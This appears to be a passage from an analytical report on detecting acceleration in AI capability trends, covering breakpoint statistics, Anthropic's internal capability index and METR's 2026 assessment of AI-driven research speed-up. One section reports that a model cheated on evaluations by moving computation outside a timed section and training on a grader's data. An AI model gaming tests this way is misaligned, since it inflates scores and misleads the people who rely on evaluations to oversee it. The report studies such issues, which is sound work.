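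*general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* also argues that the bends in the index and the time horizon may come from a shared measurement artefact, and so may not corroborate each other. This objection is weaker for the time horizon because METR gives every model the same collection of tasks, so new benchmarks can't have bent its trend. But those tasks are mostly technical ones that a program can score, so the time horizon could still share the index's bias towards what reasoning models do well.

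A one-time shift fits the evidence better. It accounts for the approximate date, the jump in level and the success of the separate lines. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the leading models in April 2024, had time horizons of about six minutes, and models that could do only such short tasks are unlikely to have nearly doubled the pace of the whole industry by helping with research. The 2024 speed-up therefore probably did not come from the feedback loop, but it shows how a new training method can produce a bend of the size that evaluators would look for.

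Calling a change of speed "one-time" does not specify what happens afterward. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) describes AI capability as the sum of two S-shaped curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. In its fit, the base-model curve passed its steepest point just after o1-preview came out. The paper attributes the substantial improvement of the two years before its publication to better reasoning. It predicted that reasoning would soon pass its own steepest point, after which progress would level off unless there was another breakthrough.

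The prediction follows largely from the choice of curve. An S-curve always levels off, and the paper acknowledges that it built a plateau into its model. It also tested the fit on the same data it had used to draw the curves, which Epoch AI's comparison avoided. No plateau had appeared by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored about 7 points more than GPT-5.2 Pro had six months earlier. That pace, about 15 points a year, is almost the same as Epoch AI's slope after the 2024 breakpoint. Reasoning models seem to have raised the rate of progress for more than a year and a half, not just the level of capability.

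Reasoning models could still have caused the shift if the gains were confined to easily checked tasks. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so the speed-up should be largest in mathematics and programming. WeirdML's tasks are also checkable but have unusual conditions, and the trend there is straight, which suggests that the gains may be narrower still.

*Think Fast* (2026) measured a related quantity, the time horizon of models that answer without writing out their reasoning, and found that it doubled every 246 days in mathematics and science and every 387 days in language and reasoning tasks. These figures show that progress is faster in some fields, but they don't show whether it sped up in some fields and not in others. To test the narrow reading properly, evaluators would need several years of scores on tasks that are hard to check, starting well before September 2024. Epoch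 AI says the main limit on its study was a shortage of benchmarks covering a wide enough range of models.

Reasoning models, and the reinforcement learning used to train them, probably sped up progress on technical tasks with checkable answers. It is unknown whether progress in other abilities sped up as much.

### Better tests

Ho and colleagues call their detection method "fairly *ad hoc*". Its main weakness is that it applies the same threshold to all data, although a slope ratio of 2 is strong evidence of acceleration when the data are precise and weak evidence when they are noisy.

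*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used a test that takes the noise into account. The benchmark measures how well models design AI research experiments and interpret the results. For every release date with at least three models on each side, Jaffe and Sherburn fitted separate lines to the earlier and later models and calculated an F-statistic, which is larger when the two lines fit the data much better than a single line does. The date with the largest F-statistic is the most likely breakpoint.

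They then estimated how large that value could become by chance. They created 3,000 artificial histories with no change of speed by taking the single straight line and adding errors drawn at random from its actual errors. They searched each history for its best breakpoint in the same way. If few of these histories have as high a peak as the real data, the change in the real data is unlikely to be due to chance.

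The test found a clear break in one score but not in another from the same experiments. For the amount of computing a model needs to match a human expert's result, the F-statistic peaked at 26.5 in December 2025, a value that fewer than one in 1,000 artificial histories reached. The F-statistic for the quality of the model's final result peaked in the same month, at 7.2. Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single trend for that score because 12% of the artificial histories had a peak at least as high.

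If the date of the change had been chosen in advance, an F-statistic of 7.2 would have looked convincing, because with about 17 models it would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Searching for the best date raised that probability to 12%. When Epoch AI applied AIC and BIC to the 2024 data, it made no specific allowance for such a search.

To estimate the size of the change, Jaffe and Sherburn also repeated the analysis on 1,000 resampled versions of the results, searching for a new breakpoint each time. The search returned the original date in only 48% of them. The computing measure doubled every 14 months before the break and every 3 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0) after it. Holding the date fixed would have given a narrower interval, 2.3 to 4.8 months, and made the estimate look more certain than it was.

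With this approach, evaluators can choose the false-alarm rate in advance. Suppose they set it at 5%, and this stricter standard lowers the detection rate from 90% to 50%. With the same 10% prior, the probability that an alarm reflects real acceleration would rise from 21% to 53%. But the test would miss half of the real cases, or detect them later.

Because the test needs three models after the breakpoint, it is also better suited to finding past changes of speed than to detecting new ones promptly. Anterola and colleagues propose a fixed baseline, which avoids the search for a breakpoint because the evaluator chooses the comparison period in advance, but it still needs a margin for noise.

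Ho and colleagues suggest using methods from time-series analysis and from sequential testing, which statisticians developed for data that arrive one observation at a time. In one common sequential method, the evaluator predicts each new model's score from the old trend, subtracts the prediction and a small allowance from the actual score, and adds the result to a running total. The evaluator resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative and raises an alarm when it passes a limit. Several moderately good models in a row are therefore enough to raise an alarm, but a single lucky one seldom is. The evaluator can use simulations to set the limit so that a steady trend would cause a false alarm only once in, say, ten years, however often new models appear. A higher limit makes false alarms rarer, but more models have to beat the old trend before the evaluator detects a real acceleration.

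## What did Anthropic find when it applied the test to its own models?

In April 2026, Anthropic found that its models had begun improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, and it credited human researchers with the change. By October, it was reportedly giving a narrower estimate of about 1.7 times. At least until September, it maintained that AI had not doubled its rate of progress.

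### Why Anthropic turned to the trend

Anthropic used to test for automated research with a set of difficult tasks, equating certain scores with hours of skilled human work. A model that failed them probably lacked the abilities needed to speed up research much. By April, Anthropic could no longer use the tasks to rule out those abilities. It reported that Claude Mythos Preview passed every four-hour and eight-hour mark, and the 40-hour mark on two of the three tasks that had one. On one task, the model made a piece of chip-level code run 399 times faster, exceeding the 300-fold speed-up that counted as 40 hours of work.

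The high scores also needed checking by hand, because Mythos Preview cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen on these tasks before. In a test of how fast it could make training code run, it moved the computation outside the timed section. In a forecasting test, it found the grader's data and trained its forecasting model on it. Anthropic left such runs out of the results.

Anthropic's main reason for deciding that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold was that staff worked with it every day and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

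But this judgement covers only AI that replaces researchers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in February, before Mythos Preview, and objected that its argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR also thought the report's staff survey was too small and coarse to show much about the level of risk.

The capability trend could in principle fill this gap. Anthropic planned to use it to rule out acceleration. If general capability was not speeding up, AI could not be speeding it up, unless its help was only offsetting a slowdown. A bend would not prove anything by itself and would only be a reason to investigate. Anthropic found a bend the first time it used the trend.

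### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic copied Epoch AI's program for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and added its own data. The resulting Anthropic ECI (AECI) covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic fitted all the data together to put public and internal benchmarks on one scale of difficulty. But only a few models and benchmarks link the public and internal data, so AECI scores can't be compared with public ECI scores, even though both scales put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

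To measure the trend, Anthropic took each model's best result across settings, such as different amounts of reasoning, and kept only the models that had beaten every earlier Anthropic model. This left eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview was the ninth. The sample is very small, but Anthropic argued that the trend had been steady enough for a real departure to stand out.

Anthropic estimated the error in each score by repeating the fit 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error for Mythos Preview was large because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty, since another reasonable choice could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It kept the benchmarks it regularly tracks, and acknowledged that this was also a selection.

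It also checked the bend in two ways. First, it removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models, and found the slope ratio relatively stable. Second, it refitted the index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. If so, the bend at Mythos Preview would mean very little.

The second check is more valuable because it effectively counts the test's past false alarms. But Anthropic published no figures from it, so outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic's test raised fewer false alarms than the one Ho and colleagues had simulated.

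### How the breakpoint changes the answer

Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three frontier models before Mythos Preview, rather than searching for the best one. The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The lowest ratio came from the break at Opus 4.5, where the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. That ratio would not count as an acceleration under the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues proposed, while the highest would be more than twice the threshold.

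The 4.3 probably comes from a break at Opus 4.6. The line through all frontier models up to that point rises 13.6 points a year. Anterola and colleagues found a rise of 53.9 points a year between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which is 4.0 times as fast and close to the top of Anthropic's range.

Only 61 days separate the two models, so a one-point error in either score changes the rate by 6 points a year. Anthropic later put the 95% interval for its strongest version of Mythos Preview at 156.2 to 162.8. The rate is about 40 points a year higher at the top of that interval than at the bottom, a difference larger than the whole slope after Opus 4.5 in the more cautious fit.

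The method affects the result even when the starting model is the same. Anterola and colleagues got 43.6 points a year from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, compared with Anthropic's 28.8. They drew a line between the two models' scores. On their figures, Opus 4.5 scored about 4 points below a steady rise of 15.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus, which made their line steeper. A fitted line doesn't have to pass through that low score. If its two parts have to meet, as in Epoch AI's version of the test, the later part starts higher and climbs less steeply.

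All three of Anthropic's breakpoints were close to the end of the data, where Epoch AI had refused to look for one. A company that wants early warning has to look there, but doing so made the April result depend mostly on one model with an uncertain score. Anthropic acknowledged this uncertainty, writing that it didn't know whether the change of slope would continue.

### Did AI cause the bend?

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its rate of progress. It called them independent, but only one concerns what caused the bend. The other three concern the effect Mythos Preview was having, or would have later.

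Anthropic's one argument about the cause of the gains is that people made the advances. It interviewed the people involved in the gains it could identify, and confirmed that they had worked without significant help from the AI models available at the time. Anthropic described this as its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive. External reviewers received more detail than the public. METR and Epoch AI tested the model before its release, but tests of a finished model can't show who had the ideas behind it.

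Interviews are good for tracing a big idea to a person but much worse for measuring time saved. A researcher may have had the decisive idea alone but reached it a month earlier because AI wrote the code for the experiments that failed. The interviews also covered only the gains that Anthropic could identify, so they could miss a speed-up that came from hundreds of small improvements nobody would think to mention.

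Even so, Anthropic may well have been right about this period. After its own investigation in the autumn, METR wrote that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints that conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic's second argument was that any help from AI before the bend must have come from Mythos Preview's predecessors. Anyone outside the company can check this. The argument rules out Mythos Preview as the cause of the bend, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was still below its threshold. If older models had already doubled the rate of progress, the company would have passed the threshold without noticing.

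The productivity argument was that the fourfold uplift staff reported in the survey meant a progress multiplier below 2. This argument is also about future progress, since staff were describing how much Mythos Preview helped them. Outsiders could not check the survey answers or how the uplift was converted into a multiplier.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the uplift from another figure, Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Only Anthropic could verify that figure. Kwa assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and every model he tried gave an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. Some of his colleagues disagree. If he is right, AI was helping a great deal, though not necessarily enough to double the rate of progress.

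Finally, Anthropic pointed to early claims of AI breakthroughs that had proved less significant on inspection. In some cases, the complete timeline made it unclear who deserved the credit. Anthropic acknowledged that it had followed up only reported successes. It could therefore correct exaggerated claims but not discover contributions that everyone had overlooked. Nobody outside the company could examine the individual cases.

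So the claim that people caused the bend depended on interviews that the public could not see. The other arguments instead support the conclusion that Mythos Preview was unlikely to double the rate of progress from then on, which could be tested only with later models.

### One jump or a faster trend?

Opus 4.7, the next model Anthropic released, was back on the old trend. It scored 1.0 point above the line through the frontier models up to Opus 4.6, a difference within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the same line, or about five months ahead of it.

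Opus 4.8 followed in May with a score of 155.5, compared with 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview on the same tests. Anthropic used only 11 evaluations this time, down from 25 for earlier launches. Neither Opus model set a company record, so neither entered the calculation, and the slope ratios stayed at 1.86 to 4.3. A drawback of the method is that a lucky record raises the ratio immediately, and later models that don't set records can't lower it.

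Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic also released with extra safeguards as Claude Fable 5, set the next record in June. It scored 161.3, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. A gain of 2.4 points in two months is about 14 points a year, almost exactly the old rate.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had raised the trend once without making it steeper. If each model were speeding up work on the next, Mythos 5 should have been further above the old line than Mythos Preview was, but it was not. Anthropic added that, by its unpublished internal measures, the help from AI was "well short of" a doubling, with most of the benefit in engineering rather than research judgement. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, but the tasks were too easy to show the limit of the model's abilities.

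The reasoning is sound, but it needs more than two models. The table shows how far above the old trend line Anthropic's best model would be if Mythos Preview were a single jump, and if the rate of progress had risen permanently in October 2025, the date from which METR later measured.

| Month in 2026 | Single jump | Lasting rate of 1.5 times | Lasting rate of 2 times | Actual model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
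| April | 5.8 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 5.8 (Mythos Preview) |
| June | 5.8 | 4.5 | 9.1 | about 5.8 (Mythos 5) |
| July | 5.8 | 5.1 | 10.2 | about 5 (Opus 5) |
| October | 5.8 | 6.8 | 13.6 | – |

The June and July figures for the actual models are rough, because Anthropic refits the whole index each time and every score moves a little. They fit a single jump very well and a lasting rate of 1.5 times nearly as well, since the two predictions never differ by more than 2.4 points and the score of Mythos 5 is uncertain by about 4 points in either direction. A lasting doubling fits worse but is still just within the error. Anthropic therefore had fair evidence against a doubling in June and almost none against a smaller acceleration.

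Opus 5's result made the single-jump explanation less plausible. The model scored 162.1 in July (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3), nominally the highest score so far, but Anthropic could not distinguish this from Mythos 5's score and did not count it as a record. Opus 5 was the first model in the cheaper Opus class to score above the old trend. If Mythos Preview had been above the trend only because it belonged to a more powerful class, the Opus models should have stayed on the trend.

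Anthropic still did not see a further change of slope, but it now called the picture "not conclusive". It also described the help from AI as "short of" a doubling, after writing "well short of" about a month earlier, though the missing word may mean little. However, its measures of internal use showed no jump when Opus 5 arrived, and one would expect a jump if the model had been a large practical advance for researchers.

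Better tests might have given a clearer answer. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complained that the tests of autonomy were saturated, that the company was relying on impressions, and that he saw no sign of a fix. Anthropic had, however, added a harder version of its task on speeding up training code, which starts from code that is already well optimised. This version did separate the models, with Opus 5 achieving a 14-fold speed-up and Mythos 5 an 8-fold one. But both far exceeded the fourfold mark that Anthropic uses for this task, so the new version could not rule out an acceleration either.

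### From "short of a doubling" to 1.7 times

In a September system card, Anthropic reported that the research abilities of Opus 5.5 were at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1, its latest Mythos model, and that its internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". According to thezvi, the same card estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The two statements are compatible, but an estimate of at least 1.5 does not exclude 2, so the denial depended heavily on the words "sustained" and "AI-attributable".

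The outside evaluator METR (2026) had only ten business days to test Opus 5.5 on five tasks. It aimed to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. Tests of a model's abilities can help answer the first question, but they provide little evidence on the second. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, which METR then approved. Anthropic described the external findings as consistent with its own conclusion, while METR noted that it had not tried to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

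Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the figure of about 1.7 appeared in October in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Haiku 5.5 is a small, cheap model and could not have set a record. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that it succeeded 3.3% of the time on a test of complex cyber operations, compared with 67.6% for Opus 5.5. The 1.7 must therefore reflect the company's overall trend. It also includes every cause of faster progress, so AI's share would be smaller.

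The evidence for acceleration was stronger than in April, even though the ratio was lower. The April range, 1.86 to 4.3, depended on a few months of data and one exceptional model. The new ratio is based on a longer record with several strong models, so it is much less likely to be a fluke.

This figure alone still can't exclude a single jump. If progress had continued at the old rate all year except for one jump of 5.8 points in the middle, a line fitted to that year would be roughly 1.5 to 1.6 times as steep as before, which is only a little below the reported ratio. The evidence against a single jump comes from models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR's estimate rose to 1.9 when it included them, and thezvi accepts that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued for a single jump at Mythos Preview.

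Anthropic's formal conclusion changed less than its description of the trend. In April it reported a bend in the trend, caused by people and very uncertain in size. In June it reported a single step with no further acceleration. By October it reportedly found a rate of progress well above the old one, though still below the doubling that its policy requires. The description changed mainly because new models kept scoring above the old trend line.

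The company also became more willing to give AI some of the credit. In the November statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised a report on where the company stood relative to its own threshold.

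## What did METR's 2026 investigation of Anthropic find?

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the increase. Both conclusions are uncertain, and outsiders have to take them partly on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

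### What METR could examine

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, which METR needed mostly to analyse data.

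Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents. It also shared staff surveys and internal documents about research AI had done on its own. METR interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide range of agreed topics that excluded the most sensitive ones. In a passage thezvi reprints, METR says Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. The company still shared more than the original plan required, according to HeadTopics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers*.

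*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores. Two Anthropic researchers also collected data for METR, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. METR believed they knew as much as anyone at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help probably prevented mistakes, but it also made METR more dependent on the company it was assessing.

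### Who controlled the redactions

METR chose its own methods, drew its own conclusions, and submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence behind them.

METR's only safeguard was the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. It used this right, and listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, but no other outside expert has access to it.

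Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in the statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because spreading a method for accelerating AI research would increase the danger METR was investigating. But readers can't tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous and how much was only valuable to competitors.

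### How much faster?

METR's main estimate is that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. In one year, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks as it had between October 2023 and October 2025, according to a passage quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

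The table compares this estimate with others.

| Estimate | Rate of progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Same analysis with other assumptions | 1.1–2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

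The last row is the judgement of most of the METR staff on the project, based on everything they had seen, including the evidence that Anthropic removed. It is therefore a different kind of estimate from the 1.9, and its range is not a confidence interval.

The confidence interval in the first row makes the main estimate look more precise than it is, because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The assumption can matter this much because the index has no natural unit. If the hardest tasks are assumed to be further apart in difficulty, recent models must have improved more to solve them. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so benchmark scores alone can't show whether Anthropic's progress barely accelerated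 or nearly tripled in speed.

### Was the baseline unusually slow?

METR compared the past year with a baseline period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow during the baseline period, a return to its normal rate would look like acceleration. METR lists this as one reason it might have overestimated the change. For example, if Anthropic's normal rate was a fifth higher than the measured baseline, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

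Earlier evidence makes this a real possibility. In the figures Anterola and colleagues used, Anthropic's best score rose unusually slowly in the nine months before Claude Opus 4.5. Todd suggested in April that Anthropic had been lagging on the public index and might simply have caught up. A company that catches up accelerates relative to its own past progress, even if the industry does not.

The estimate of 1.4, which includes models from all developers, raises a similar doubt. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case the true acceleration is smaller. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case their scores are a poor guide to its progress. METR did not settle on either explanation, and the 1.4 estimate deserves more attention than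 a reader would give it after seeing only the headline figure of "twice as fast".

### What the unreleased models added

Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by the time of the report. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express. Including the newest models raised the estimate to 1.9, from 1.7 in Anthropic's system card.

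They also helped METR distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, which METR could not rule out using the public models alone.

Anthropic found that its models up to Opus 4.6 improved by 13.6 points a year. If that was the old rate, a single jump would leave the company's best model about 6 points above the old trend line permanently. A lasting increase to 1.9 times the old rate would put it 9 points above the line by July 2026 and 12 points above by October. The two predictions differ by about 3 points in July, which is within the error of a single score, and by 6 points in October. Three more months of data, from models the public could not see, therefore made a lasting change considerably more plausible.

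An unreleased model has no release date, so METR used the date when it became available to most Anthropic employees. This date is also more useful for studying a feedback loop, because staff can use a model in their research long before the public hears of it. But the comparison is fair only if older models are dated similarly. Mythos Preview reached staff six weeks before its announcement, and giving only the newest models such early dates would make the end of the trend too steep.

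### How METR attributed the acceleration

Training compute was the most obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration. Anthropic's training runs had been growing for years, but that steady growth was already part of the old rate of progress, so compute could explain an acceleration only if it had started to grow faster. METR had data on training compute for many parts of Anthropic's work and was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause. In April, Todd had thought an unusually large training run might explain Mythos Preview, since the model cost about five times as much. METR's finding makes compute an unlikely explanation for the year as a whole.

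METR's investigation does not rule out every cause other than AI. More staff, more chips for experiments or better ideas from people could also have raised the rate of progress. METR examined headcount and records of which staff were credited with progress, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR concluded that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI's contribution had grown since then.

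The most concrete evidence of AI's contribution that readers can see comes from the interviews. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Running more experiments could speed up progress even if AI never came up with an important idea.

In informal Slack polls in October, staff also estimated that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR gave the polls very little weight because people had put little effort into their answers and because a gain in one person's productivity does not produce an equal gain for the company.

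METR had other reasons to be cautious about such answers. In a survey of AI use published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. METR's own staff reported the smallest increase of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but they would also be consistent with a wide range of other effects. An uplift of 12 would make progress only about 1.6 times as fast under the conversion that Anthropic used in April. A true twelvefold increase in serial speed would make progress about 2.9 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula (⅔ × 12^0.55 + ⅓).

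METR estimated, by judgement rather than calculation, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, and called the figure substantially uncertain. Anthropic's own staff had not agreed on AI's share. The conclusion that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration is therefore much firmer than the 80% estimate, which depends partly on evidence that Anthropic removed.

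### What 80% means for the progress multiplier

If the old rate of progress is 1, the new rate is 1.9, an increase of 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it added 0.72 and other causes added 0.18.

Adding AI's contribution to the old rate gives 1 + 0.72 = 1.72, which is how fast Anthropic would be progressing if AI were the only change. Without AI, Anthropic would still have its new staff and their ideas, and would be progressing at a rate of 1.18. AI therefore makes progress 1.9 / 1.18 = 1.61 times as fast as it would be without AI. This second figure is closer to the definition of the progress multiplier.

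The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Overall rate | AI's share of the extra progress | Old rate plus AI's part | Overall rate divided by the rate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.31 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| 1.9 | 100% | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 3.0 | 80% | 2.60 | 2.14 |

The overall rate and AI's share are both so uncertain that the multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to more than 2. The causes may also multiply each other's effects, since a new employee gets more done with good AI tools than without them. If they do, and AI's share is 80%, AI's multiplier is 1.9^0.8, or about 1.67.

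The calculation also assumes that AI contributed nothing to the old rate. If AI had already made progress 10% faster during the baseline period, the multiplier would rise from 1.61 to about 1.74, because removing AI today would also remove that earlier help.

Another problem is that the 1.9 describes the whole year since October 2025, whereas the 80% applies to October 2026. If AI's share was much smaller in late 2025, its average contribution over the year was below 0.72. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, so the rate in October 2026 may have been above 1.9.

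### Bottlenecks and autonomous research

METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It considered limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments and data. It was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers can't see what changed METR's mind.

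The finding does not settle the dispute over whether a shortage of chips would hold back research, because a company whose chip supply keeps growing can continue to improve its models even if chips are its main bottleneck. To show that AI labour could keep accelerating progress without more chips, METR would need evidence about how much additional AI labour raises research output when compute stays fixed.

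METR still saw a significant risk that better models could lead to even faster acceleration. In a comment quoted by thezvi, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on the automation of its research and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that automation could be nearly complete by the end of that year. This forecast assumes that the remaining research tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones.

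So far, AI has mostly helped human researchers rather than replaced them. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of model training. But Anthropic staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of training, and METR expected this to matter more soon.

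If METR's attribution is roughly right, AI has greatly accelerated research at one company by complementing its researchers. Karnofsky allowed for this possibility in 2024 when he proposed a tripwire for acceleration "by any mechanism". This acceleration would not have triggered a safety policy based only on whether AI can replace researchers.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Based on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR itself is more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

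The review concerns a risk report that Anthropic published in August. In the public version, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. It was less definite in the private version, which METR also read. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was a factor just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2.

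METR calculated that one of the main indicators in the private version pointed to a 1.97-fold acceleration, a figure Brinsa also reports. METR thought describing the result as about 2 would have been more informative than describing it as below 2. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to 2.

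The dispute also depends on what progress is compared with, so more precise measurements alone would not settle it. If METR's baseline is treated as the rate without AI, the threshold is a ratio of 2, and an estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether Anthropic has reached it. But Anthropic's policy requires double the rate it would expect today without significant help from AI. On the additive reading, that rate is 1.18 times the baseline, so the required ratio is about 2.4 and Anthropic falls short.

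If AI's share stays at 80%, overall progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before to meet this requirement. That is within the range METR considers plausible, but well above its best estimate. The policy also makes a comparison with the fastest past rate without AI, which could raise the requirement further, especially if people caused much of the acceleration in late 2025. Cotra's reading is therefore possible, but the published figures better support the narrower conclusion that the speed of Anthropic's overall progress has roughly doubled, and that AI alone probably did not double it.

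McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He did not say whether he accepted Cotra's reading, and left the question of the threshold to Anthropic's promised report.

### How the result compares with expectations

METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's translation of the report, the team reasoned that research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, so a clear acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in other inputs. The result is somewhat more credible because it went against the team's expectations.

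Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. His earlier estimates concerned the effect of AI, so they are best compared with the AI-caused multiplier of 1.6 to 1.7, not the overall 1.9. By his formula, a multiplier that large would require Anthropic's staff to work 3.3 to 3.8 times as fast, whereas his best guess in April was 1.55 times. Better models that arrived after April may explain some of the gap.

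Kwa came closer in July, when he inferred from Anthropic's code output that AI had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling serial speed gives a multiplier of about 1.3, so Kwa's estimate implied a multiplier of at least 1.3. METR's evidence is still consistent with Greenblatt's prediction of about 1.2. The multiplier would be about 1.2 if the overall ratio is 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of the increase.

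thezvi was not surprised by the result, partly because Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in September. He supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the full report.

### How far the result can be trusted

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR accordingly limits its main conclusion to "well-specified tasks". Anthropic's models may be improving twice as fast at what the index measures but more slowly at open-ended work. Naam, who argues that benchmark trends exaggerate progress in real work, says that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's on how its models perform inside the company. METR, however, notes that the index has sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects.

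The objection is weaker for AI research than for most work, because writing code and running experiments involve many well-specified tasks. Faster progress on those tasks can accelerate research even if models remain poor at choosing research directions. But this would not justify claiming that general capability in its full sense is rising twice as fast.

Brinsa raises a different concern, that a model may help build its successor for months while outsiders know only about the model before it. METR's report appeared within weeks of the last of the three training runs, but only because Anthropic had invited the investigation and agreed to share the scores. As each generation of models arrives sooner, outsiders have less time to react before the next one is in use.

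## Does pretraining loss show acceleration more clearly than benchmarks?

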